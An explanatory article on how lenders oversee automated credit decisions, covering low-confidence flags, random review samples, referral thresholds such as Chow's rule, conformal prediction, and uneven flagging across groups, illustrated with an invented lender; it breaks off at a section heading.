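# Random review samples and low-confidence flags in automated lending: how people check decisions that a system makes alone

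## How automated lending works and where people check it

Automated lending is the use of software to approve or reject credit applications without a person reviewing each one. Lenders use it for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and home loans. Upstart, an American company that runs a lending platform, stated in 2026 that more than 90% of the loans on it were fully automated, with no intervention by its own staff. That figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how many rejections a person reviewed. German banks have kept more people in the process. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of research at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet and society, reports that these banks mostly use fixed if-then rules rather than adaptive AI and that branch staff still take in many applications.

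Lenders automate to save time and labour, and some evidence suggests that software also lends more profitably. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each application to an automated system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications produced some 140,000 loans. The automated loans earned roughly 10% more profit, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. These results cover only loans that the lender made, so they do not show how often either method turned away someone who deserved credit.

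A lender that takes people out of individual decisions needs another way to find mistakes. Many lenders have staff decide the cases the software marks as uncertain and check a random sample of the cases it decided alone.

### From application to decision

Suppose a salaried employee applies online for a €10,000 loan to replace a car. The application form asks for income, housing costs, employment and existing debts, and every later step works from these answers. In *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German lending, a banking expert says that online forms have no free-text field, so circumstances that fit none of the boxes go unrecorded.

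The lender then adds data of its own and data it buys. In the German process, the bank calculates an internal rating from income, spending and account history. It also gets a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many businesses. The bureau's score reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans.

Software combines these inputs into an estimate of creditworthiness, usually a single number, though the details differ between commercial products. Oracle's *Process Flow*, the documentation of a loan-processing product, describes one score from a questionnaire and another from data such as salary, number of credit lines and bureau score. The product can also calculate the maximum the applicant is eligible to borrow. If an applicant requests €10,000 but is eligible for only €8,000, the decision concerns €8,000.

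Policy rules come after the score or run alongside it. Managers write them to set conditions on particular kinds of loan. For example, the car lender in the American experiment required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower asked for more than 125% of the car's value. Other rules set how the software estimates living costs or which kinds of income count.

The cut-offs, the scores at which the outcome changes, come last. German banks present the result as a traffic light, with green for approval, red for rejection and yellow for an indecisive result. Oracle's documentation lists the same three outcomes as "approve, manual or decline". In the banks that Züger and colleagues describe, green and red are recommendations to front-office staff, and a yellow light sends the file to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. At a fully automated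 lender, green and red take effect at once. Each is an automated decision, meaning an approval or rejection that takes effect without a person looking at the application.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns against assuming that software will hand unusual cases to a person. A system can register high uncertainty and still decide a case itself if its designers gave it no way to pass the case on.

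### The flagged queue and the sampled queue

A hypothetical lender, used as the running example, receives 10,000 applications a month. Its software approves 6,000 and rejects 3,000 on its own. It puts a low-confidence flag on the other 1,000, which sends them to a person because the software's measure of its own certainty was too low.

Those 1,000 cases form the flagged queue. Each has a provisional decision, which is the outcome the software would have given, and a reviewer confirms or replaces it before the applicant gets an answer. Reviewers must do this work every month, even if the lender doesn't want to learn anything about its system.

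For the sampled queue, the lender picks some of the other 9,000 automated decisions at random, regardless of how confident the software was. A reviewer goes through each selected file after the applicant already has the answer. The lender could skip this queue and still serve every customer, so it is easy to cut when staff are short. The lender uses the queue mainly to learn about the decisions that nobody looked at, although a reviewer may also correct some individual cases.

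People may not do better than software on hard cases. HIIG's researchers consider human judgement indispensable where a case is ambiguous, but in the American experiment the software's lead in profit grew with more complex loans, where default was harder to predict. The human underwriters in that experiment were competing with other lenders for business and favoured risky loans just under the 125% limit, so they are a poor guide to how a reviewer with nothing to sell would perform. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a flagged case will be decided well once a person reviews it.

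### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves or changes a decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in or override it. Solytics Partners, a software vendor, makes this distinction and lists credit approvals among the decisions that need a human in the loop, but a platform that automates nine loans in ten does not work this way. The European Commission defines a human in the loop more strictly, as "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", and Züger and colleagues report that the Commission thought this neither possible nor desirable as a general method.

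At the invented lender, people are in the loop for the 1,000 flagged cases. For the other 9,000, they are at best on the loop, and only if the people who review the sample have the power to act. Reviewers have that power if they can reopen a wrongful rejection and offer the loan, but not if they can only record the mistake for statistics. Approvals are harder to undo because the borrower may already have a contract and the money.

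The EDPS says human oversight consists of monitoring, evaluating and being able to intervene. It considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before an output takes effect. By that standard, reviewing a random sample of past decisions comes late for the applicants in it, but it can help future applicants if the lender traces an error to a faulty rule and fixes it.

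### Appeals, complaints and model validation

Lenders also learn of mistakes from the applicants they reject. An applicant can appeal, which means asking the lender to reconsider, or complain about how the lender behaved, possibly to a regulator. In a German case recorded in Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, Deutsche Kreditbank's system rejected a customer's credit card application despite the customer's good credit history and high income. The customer asked for the reasons and later complained to the Berlin data protection authority, which in 2023 fined the bank €300,000 for violating the customer's rights to information.

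That case came to light because one person was confident enough in their finances to find the rejection odd, not because a review sample caught it. Many applicants who are wrongly rejected will assume that the lender had its reasons, and someone who has just received a loan they cannot afford has little reason to object. Appeals and complaints can expose serious faults, but their number does not indicate how many errors occur.

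Model validation examines the software itself. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. One part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as products, customers and markets change. None of this requires anyone to open an applicant's file and check whether the decision was right.

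Validation can also miss a large part of the pipeline. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. A bank could validate its scoring model thoroughly without validating its policy rules. The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. File review covers the rules too, because the reviewer sees the decision that the whole process produced.

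### What counts as an error

An error is a decision that breaks the lender's policy, is based on wrong data, or would be reversed on full and fair review. Approving a loan that later defaults is not necessarily an error, because some careful borrowers lose their jobs.

Wrong data is often entered correctly but misdescribes the applicant. A bank adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would begin in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income and would have rejected him if nobody had intervened.

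The automated system at Westpac, an Australian bank, misapplied lending policy. It approved about 260,000 home loans between December 2011 and March 2015, according to ASIC, the country's financial regulator. For about 50,000 of them, customers had declared living expenses above a standard benchmark, but the bank did not use the declared figures. Bright Law's *Case note* explains that the proper rule was to use the higher of the two. For about another 50,000 loans, the bank used the wrong method to assess whether customers could afford the repayments once an interest-only period ended.

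Most of those loans would have passed anyway, but about 10,500 would not have, and Westpac acknowledged that a credit officer should have assessed these before approval. They were wrongful approvals in the sense that the software should not have granted them alone, though an officer might still have granted some. The bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$35 million, subject to the court's approval. The dispute nevertheless went to judgment, and Justice Perram ordered ASIC to pay Westpac's costs. The example therefore rests on the bank's admission about its process, not on a finding that it broke the law.

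One case of wrongful rejection comes from Hamburg. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a financial company whose algorithms refused credit card applications from demonstrably creditworthy people. As in Berlin, the fine punished breaches of data protection duties towards the applicants, and the regulator did not rule that each of them should have received a card.

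Unequal treatment of groups is the kind of error that a reviewer is least likely to notice from a single file. Suppose that the invented lender's applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which the law requires it to treat alike. Of its 3,000 automated rejections each month, 2,400 are of applicants from group A, including 30 errors, and 600 are of applicants from group B, including 60 errors. A rejection in group B is eight times as likely to be wrong, yet each of the 60 files may look like an ordinary mistake.

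These kinds of error overlap. The case of the man with the severance payment would have involved both wrong data and a wrongful rejection, so a lender that tallies errors by kind has to avoid counting the same file twice.

### The invented lender's errors

The table shows what actually happened in one month. The lender knows only the first column of figures, and it reviews decisions to learn something about the other two.

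| Decisions | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated approvals | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Automated rejections | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| – of which group A | 2,400 | 30 | 1.25% |
| – of which group B | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Flagged cases (provisional decisions) | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All applications | 10,000 | 350 | 3.5% |

The error rate is the share of decisions in a given group that are errors, so anyone reporting it needs to state the group every time. This lender could truthfully say either "Our error rate is 3.5%" or "One in ten of our rejections in group B is wrong."

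### Samples and confidence intervals

The lender can estimate the error rate among its 3,000 rejections by reviewing a random sample, since reviewing all of them would defeat the point of automating. Suppose it picks 300 by lottery, so that every rejection has the same chance of selection. The lottery is essential because the 300 most recent files, or 300 that a supervisor found interesting, may differ from the rest in ways that nobody has noticed.

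If the true error rate is 3%, a sample of 300 files should contain about nine errors, but by chance it might contain five or 13. The lender sees only one sample, so it should report a range along with its estimated error rate. This range, called the confidence interval, covers the true rates that are compatible with the sample at a stated level, usually 95%. If reviewers find nine errors in the 300 files and miss none, the interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 5.5%. A larger sample would narrow it.

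The 95% means that if the lender drew many fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. It is unrelated to the software's confidence in a particular case. The software may assign a rejection a 99% chance of being right even when the lender has opened only a few files and has little idea how many of its rejections are wrong.

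## What a low-confidence flag measures

Lenders and researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three measurements: how far an applicant's score lies from the cut-off, how likely the decision is to be wrong, and how closely the applicant resembles the people in the data the software learned from. The choice of measurement changes which applicants are flagged for review.

Three applicants have provisional approval from the invented lender, which approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 10%. The borderline applicant has an ordinary credit history and an estimate of 9.8%. The newcomer moved to the country last year and has an estimate of 4%, based on what lenders call a thin file, in this case a phone contract and seven months of one bank account. The misread applicant earns €2,500 a month, but the software read the figure on a payslip as €5,200 and estimated a 2% chance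 of default. With the right income, the estimate would have been 14%, and the lender would have rejected the application.

### Distance from the cut-off

The simplest flag marks every case within a set distance of the cut-off, say from 8% to 12%, because a small change in the inputs could reverse the outcome. It catches the borderline applicant and misses the other two. A mistake so close to the cut-off costs the lender little on average, since an applicant with a 9.8% chance of default is worth almost the same to it as one with 10.2%, but it still determines whether the applicant gets the car.

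A score far from the cut-off can still be unstable. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) tested a credit-risk system by adding slight noise to its inputs. The predicted probability moved by 7.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 33 points. In such a system, slight noise could push even a 2% estimate past a 10% cut-off.

Other systems use entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability is split between two outcomes. For a default probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to analyse warnings in consumer credit. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 1, when p is 50%. With a cut-off at 50%, entropy and distance from the cut-off pick out the same cases. The invented lender's cut-off is 10%, so an entropy flag would pick out the wrong cases. Entropy is 1 for an applicant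 with a 50% chance of default, whom the lender would plainly reject, but only 0.46 for the borderline applicant.

### The probability of being wrong

A flag can also be based on the probability that the provisional decision is wrong. This differs from the probability of default, since a sound approval can still end in default. To estimate the probability of error, the lender needs past decisions that people have checked, because repayment records alone don't show which decisions were wrong.

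Such a probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the software gives 1,000 decisions a 5% chance of error, about 50 of them should turn out to be wrong. Raw model outputs are often poorly calibrated, so developers correct them. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, adjusts the raw default probability with a fitted S-shaped curve before using it. The system in *Accurate Ensembles* had a calibration error of 0.117, above the limit of 0.05 that its developers had set. They had trained it with a method that ranks the rarer class of outcomes better but distorts the probabilities, and this distortion also affected the risk band that the loan officer sees.

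A well-calibrated model can still produce flags that don't help reviewers. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a model can be calibrated by reporting the overall rate for every case. If the invented lender's software gave each of its 10,000 provisional decisions a 3.5% chance of error, it would be right on average but wouldn't help reviewers choose which files to open.

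The software works from the misread applicant's recorded income of €5,200, so it treats this person like everyone who really earns that much. If 1% of such approvals are errors and the software assigns each a 1% chance of error, it is perfectly calibrated but still doesn't single out the misread applicant. For the borderline applicant and the newcomer, the chance it assigns depends on how often reviewers have reversed decisions on similar people, and the lender may have checked very few newcomers.

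### Unfamiliar applicants

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, in which the software abstains when a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, in which it abstains when a case looks unlike the training data. In this literature, "rejecting" a case means that the software declines to decide it, not that the lender refuses credit.

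A novelty flag would catch the newcomer if the training data included few people with such short credit histories. If it included thousands, the flag would not catch the newcomer, even though such files give the software little information on which to base a prediction. Researchers call uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from randomness in the outcomes aleatoric. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they don't add information to a nearly empty credit file.

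| Applicant | Distance from cut-off | Calibrated probability of error | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Flag | Flag if reviewers often reverse similar cases | No flag |
| Newcomer | No flag | Flag if reviewers often reverse similar cases | Flag if the training data held few such people |
| Misread | No flag | No flag | No flag |

An income of €5,200 is neither close to the cutoff nor unusual, so no test flags the application with the misread income. The lender will find the mistake only if it opens the file for some other reason.

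### Chow's rule

Once the software can estimate its chance of being wrong, the lender has to decide how high that chance must be to justify a review. Most work on this question goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition. Let p be the probability that the provisional decision is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Letting the decision stand costs pL on average. Referring it to a reviewer costs c, assuming for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. The lender should therefore refer the decision when pL is greater than c, that is, when p is greater than c/L.

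Suppose a review costs the invented lender €20 and an error costs it €400. The threshold is then 20/400, or 5%. Provisional decisions in the flagged queue are wrong 20% of the time, so letting one stand would cost €80 on average, four times the price of a review. Automated decisions are wrong about 1.7% of the time, so letting one stand would cost about €7 on average, and reviewing all of them would lose money.

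*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule in terms of the probability of being right. The software should decide alone only when that probability is at least 1 − c/L, which is 95% for the invented lender. In the paper's own example, an error costs four times as much as a review, so the minimum is 75%.

When both kinds of error cost the same, the range of probabilities that the rule sends for review is centred on 50%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error. The software then decides alone if the probability of one outcome is above 80% or below 20%, and refers everything in between for review.

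Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections rarely cost a lender the same amount. Suppose a wrongful approval costs €1,000 and a wrongful rejection €200, and let q be the probability that a full and fair review would approve the applicant. Approving then costs (1 − q) × €1,000 on average, and rejecting costs q × €200. A €20 review is cheaper than either when q is between 10% and 98%, so the software may decide alone only when q is below 10%, where it rejects, or above 98%, where it approves.

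The result depends heavily on what the lender counts as a cost. If it counts only its own lost profit and values a wrongful rejection at €50, the lower limit rises from 10% to 40%. The software could then reject someone who had almost a 40% chance of deserving the loan, without any review. Chow's rule includes the harm to that person only if the lender assigns it a value in euros.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, considers the rule inappropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, as they usually are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any consistent bias in the estimates raises the expected cost. If the invented lender's software overstates its chance of being right by three percentage points, it will refer cases only when the true chance of error exceeds 8%. Every case between 5% and 8% will go unreviewed,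 although a review would have been worth the money.

### The share automated and the error rate

A selective classifier is a system that decides some cases and passes on the rest. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk is the error rate among them. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence measure is any good, lowers the risk too.

For the invented lender, the trade-off looks like this. The last row supposes that the next 1,000 least certain decisions contain 40 errors.

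| Share automated | Automated decisions | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 350 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 150 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 110 | 1.4% |

The first 1,000 reviews cost €20,000 and cover errors worth €80,000. The next 1,000 cost the same but cover errors worth €16,000, so they don't pay for themselves. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts that Chow had already described these diminishing returns, with the trade most effective at the start and less rewarding as the desired error rate falls.

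A lender that cannot put a cost on its errors can instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate and automate as many decisions as that allows, or set the share of decisions it wants to automate and minimize the error rate. Franc and Prusa (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches and the cost-based one lead to the same form of rule, which in effect refers the most uncertain cases first. The choice of approach affects only the threshold for referral. A manager who decides to automate 90% of decisions has therefore implied a cost for errors, perhaps without realizing it.

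### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For a lender, the possible answers are "approve" and "reject". The software can act on the answer if the set contains only one, but the case goes to a person if it contains both.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Suppose the invented lender wants a 99% guarantee and has 999 past cases in which a full review established the right decision.

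1. For each past case, it takes the probability that the software gave to the right decision and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the software was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the 999 results from lowest to highest and takes the 990th, because 99% of 999 + 1 is 990. Suppose this value is 0.80.
3. For a new applicant, it keeps every answer whose result is no higher than 0.80, which means every answer to which the software gives a probability of at least 20%.

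If the software gives an applicant 93% for approval and 7% for rejection, only approval stays in the set and the software decides alone. If it gives 70% and 30%, both answers stay in the set and the case goes to a reviewer.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states that the set contains the right answer with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee holds even if the software's own probabilities are poorly calibrated, but it is an average over all applicants. A set with both answers in it can't be wrong, so all the failures fall on the cases that the software decides alone. If it decides 75% of cases, a failure rate of 1% overall can mean an error rate of 1.3% among the automated decisions. The average can also hide a higher failure rate in one group. A 99% guarantee would still hold if the sets were always right for nine tenths of applicants and right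 only 90% of the time for the rest.

The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. A recession or a marketing campaign aimed at students would break this assumption. Using the files that reviewers have already checked as the past cases would also break it, because those files come mostly from the flagged queue and are unusually hard. The lender would instead need a random sample of all its decisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) adds that the guarantee may fail when people disagree about the right answer, as two credit officers might about the newcomer.

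It is unclear how much such sets help the person who receives the case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between the guarantee and a decision maker's goals as "murky". When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who sees both learns only that the software couldn't rule out either one.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule is based on how likely the software is to be wrong, with the reviewer's accuracy taken as given. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel applied to fairness and accuracy in 2018, also accounts for the reviewer's accuracy. The system is trained on records of both human and automated decisions, and it sends a case to a person when the person is more likely than the software to get it right.

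At the invented lender, a review costs €20 and an error €400, so a referral pays only if the reviewer is at least five percentage points less likely to be wrong than the software. Suppose the software is 60% likely to be right about the borderline applicant, and a reviewer who sees the same figures is 62% likely. Chow's rule would refer the case because the software's 40% chance of error is far above the 5% threshold, but learning to defer would leave it with the software because the reviewer is only two points better. For the newcomer, the software might be 85% likely to be right and a reviewer who can phone the employer 95%, so that referral is worth the €20.

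Sargeant and colleagues note that a reviewer has no better access than the model to the outcome, which is whether the applicant will repay. The reviewer can do better only by having information that the software lacks or by making better use of what is in the file. The German bank adviser who knew that a customer's pension would start in ten months had such information. The human underwriters in the American car-loan experiment also had extra information, but they mostly did not use it to get better results on complex loans.

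The practical difficulty is getting the training data. To learn where reviewers do better than the system, the lender needs their decisions on a wide range of cases and a reliable record of which decisions were right. If reviewers see only flagged files, the lender has no evidence of how they would do on the others.

### How lenders set the referral band

Bank practice is simpler than most of this theory and predates most of it. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), from the American bank supervisor the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes this practice in text dating from 2007. Some banks set score ranges that work much like the German traffic light. Rules can also send a high-scoring applicant to a person for review, for example because of a past bankruptcy.

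*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the same FDIC manual, says that banks set cut-offs according to how much risk they will accept. Some use two scores, often one from the application form and one from a credit bureau. They approve applicants who pass both, reject those who fail both, and place those who pass only one in a "gray area". The bank can track losses for each combination of scores and adjust the cut-offs accordingly. This slow form of calibration works only on loans that the bank made.

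Designers of recent systems still choose thresholds and weights largely by judgement. *CredWise* labels a default probability below 15% low risk, from 15% to 30% medium and above 30% high, and states that these are not industry-standard categories. *Governing the Edge* (2026), a design for insurance underwriting, combines three confidence scores with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% and sends any case below 0.80 to a person. A score of 0.80 from such a formula does not mean an 80% chance of being right unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes.

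A lender can also set the threshold according to the number of reviewers it employs. Lenders et al. describe the usual method, which ranks a set of held-out cases by confidence and sets the threshold so that the desired share falls below it. With staff for 1,000 reviews a month, the invented lender would refer the least certain tenth. If applicants became harder to judge, the same threshold would send more files than the staff could handle. If the lender then lowered the threshold to reduce referrals, the software would decide cases that it would previously have referred.

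*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) argues that a score only ranks cases. Automating the high-confidence cases requires separate evidence, from a recent random check, that those decisions are right often enough.

### Confidence stated by language models

A conventional scoring model calculates a probability, whereas a language model can also write one when someone asks how sure it is. The difference matters for lending because firms have begun to use language models to help loan officers with mortgage files, as *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports.

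*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' stated confidence on general tests exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested referral directly, using loan approval as one of their tasks. They used 20,000 applications to LendingClub, an American lending platform, half of them accepted and half rejected, and counted a model's answer as right if it matched what had happened to the application. After predicting the outcome, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. Across all the tasks, the eight models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Models sometimes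 underestimated their accuracy too, and GPT-5-mini did so by 38 percentage points in one loan condition.

The models also had different certainty thresholds for acting. Some were as likely to act as to refer when their accuracy was only about 54%, while others were still more likely to refer when theirs was above 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Two lenders that gave the same instructions to different models could therefore end up with very different queues of flagged cases.

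After the researchers trained one model to calculate the expected cost step by step, it made the right choice almost every time, but only when they gave it an accuracy figure for the case. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. A lender can supply the figure only if it has measured the model's accuracy on its own applicants.

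These were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may do better. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on simulated companies whose exact chance of default they knew. Each model saw 25 example cases with outcomes before it estimated new ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were closest to the true probabilities. The test covered company defaults, so it does not show whether a model can identify its own wrong decisions about consumers.

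Stated confidence can be useful for ranking cases even when the numbers are inaccurate. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' risk scores were often wrong in scale but still separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The separation was best on tasks the models already did well, and on some tasks it was no better than chance. A lender could use such scores to pick the 1,000 least certain cases, but not to apply a 5% threshold.

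*MortarBench* gives the closest evidence on underwriting. Toles and colleagues asked seven models questions about synthetic bank statements and loan applications, such as which deposits count as large. The best model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included items. The researchers then had each model rate its confidence in every transaction it listed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and deleted the transactions rated below 5. The top score rose to 83.6%. Six of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse.

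The researchers also studied the mistakes that the models made without this filter, by asking each question with two different sets of documents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, answered a question wrong with one set, it was 10.7 times as likely to answer it wrong with the other as when its first answer was right. The researchers conclude that the great majority of errors came from false beliefs, such as the belief that all wire transfers are international, rather than random guessing. A lender that measures confidence by asking the model several times and checking whether its answers agree would miss many of these errors.

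### Who gets flagged

Uncertainty is greater for some groups of applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit records for 50 million anonymised American consumers to data on mortgages and lenders. They found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at separating people who later defaulted from those who didn't among minority and low-income mortgage applicants. In their model of the mortgage market, the random noise in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

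The gap in precision came mostly from the credit files. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed it, while differences in the credit reports, such as the number of loans or the length of the history, explained about half of it. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by roughly half. A lender could not achieve that by buying better software, because the newcomer's file would still contain only one phone contract.

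Sargeant and colleagues argue that if one group's files are less informative, an accurate measure of uncertainty will flag that group more often. Its members will then wait longer, and their outcomes will depend more on which loan officer gets the file. The argument rests on earlier research and a hypothetical lender, not on a new test with credit data. A flag may also help the people it delays, if the reviewer finds information the software lacked. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that a subjective second review can produce unlawful disparities if the lender has no clear and consistent guidelines for it.

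Flags can also fail a group by being too rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text to study models that abstained when their confidence was low. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five but helped the worst-served group least. On a language task, the two weakest groups started at 65% and 77% accuracy. When the model abstained on half of all cases, they reached 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes about that group.

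The same researchers found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This training requires data on each person's group, which a lender may not have.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A simple statistical model that did not use sensitive attributes still gave a marginalised group favourable decisions at only 67% of the rate for others. A more accurate neural network lowered this to 58%. Error rates also differed between the groups, and Jones and colleagues found that abstention tends to magnify such differences. Their evidence came from photographs, X-rays and text, so applying the finding to this lender is an inference. A direct test would need to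 track each group's error rate as the lender referred more loans.

Flag rates can be similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts pupils' answers and found that the software abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender category. By age, however, it abstained on 22% to 29% of cases for older pupils and 15% to 18% for younger ones. A lender that finds even flagging in one comparison therefore can't assume it in others.

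*MortarBench* shows one way flags could fall unevenly on mortgage applicants. The models had to identify deposits that might have come from abroad. They picked out 74% of deposits from people or companies with non-English names and 16% of deposits from those with English names, although the transactions were otherwise described in the same way. If a lender uses such a model to send possible foreign deposits to a reviewer, applicants who receive money from relatives with Arabic or Chinese names will get more flags, wherever the money came from.

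The invented lender has the opposite problem with group B. Its automated rejections are wrong 3% of the time overall, so software that gave each one a 3% chance of error would be calibrated for rejections as a whole. It would not have what Sargeant and colleagues call within-group calibration, because the true error rate is 1.25% in group A and 10% in group B. At €400 an error, letting a group B rejection stand costs €40 on average, twice the price of a review, so under Chow's rule a person would review all 600. The software estimates a 3% chance of error, which makes the expected cost €12, so it flags none of them. The lender could correct the probabilities for each group or set separate thresholds, but it would first have to check enough of group B's unflagged rejections to discover the 10% error rate.

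## Why random samples find errors that flags miss

Reviewers at the invented lender find one error in every five flagged files, for a total of 200 of the month's 350 errors. The other 150 are among the 9,000 automated decisions, where reviewers would have to open 60 files on average to find one. Reviewers can't learn about those errors from the flagged queue, because they would receive the same 1,000 files with the same 200 errors even if the automated decisions contained 1,500 errors instead of 150.

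Suppose the lender also picks 300 of the 9,000 automated decisions at random each month, and its reviewers notice every error in them. Each decision has a one in 30 chance of selection, so the sample should contain about five of the 150 errors, and the lender can multiply the number found by 30 to estimate the total. If a new fault then caused 300 more errors without lowering the software's confidence, the flagged queue would not change, but the sample should contain about 15 errors. The actual numbers will vary by chance.

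### The independence argument

The case for random review has three premises:

1. The software calculates a flag from the applicant's recorded data and from what it learned in training.
2. Some faults corrupt the data, the training or the policy rules without lowering the software's confidence.
3. A lottery selects files without regard to confidence.

If some faults leave confidence high, no threshold is sure to catch every error unless it refers every case. Suppose the software records an applicant's income of €2,500 as €5,200 and estimates a 1% chance of error. If the lender lowered its threshold for referral from 5% to 2%, reviewers would have many more files to open, but not this one. A threshold of 1% would catch it but miss another applicant with a misread income and an estimate of 0.5%. In a random sample, both applicants have the same chance of selection as anyone else, and the lender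 knows that chance because it chose how many files to draw.

Flags still find far more errors per hour of work than random review does, and a random sample can miss a rare fault for a long time. If reviewers sample 300 files a month, they have about a 13% chance of missing a fault that causes 60 errors a month, and about a 0.2% chance of missing it three months in a row. They will probably take more than a year to find a fault that causes one error a month.

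A random sample can include only decisions that the lender has saved. If the online form turns people away before it saves their applications, the sample will miss them.

### Research on confident errors

Researchers call confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) contrast them with known unknowns, which are mistakes a model makes with low confidence. Their example is a model trained to tell dogs from cats on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in those pictures, so the model relies on it. The model then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence, so a low-confidence flag misses the mistake.

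Some kinds of model make a larger share of their errors with high confidence than others do. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) tested software that predicts whether students will pass a course. On courses that mixed online and classroom teaching, a model built from many decision trees made more low-confidence errors than high-confidence ones, while a neural network of comparable accuracy made more high-confidence errors. A lender therefore can't tell from its software's overall accuracy how many errors the low-confidence flags will pick up.

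Some confident errors are to be expected given the model's stated confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) criticises earlier work for counting every error above a fixed confidence, typically 65%, as an unknown unknown, because many of these errors may just reflect a model performing as expected.

By this stricter standard, the invented lender's 150 unflagged errors, 1.7% of the automated decisions, could look unremarkable as a total because the software may have predicted about that many. The 60 wrongful rejections in group B stand out because the software greatly underestimated the chance of error there.

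### A broken feed, a biased label and a wrong rule

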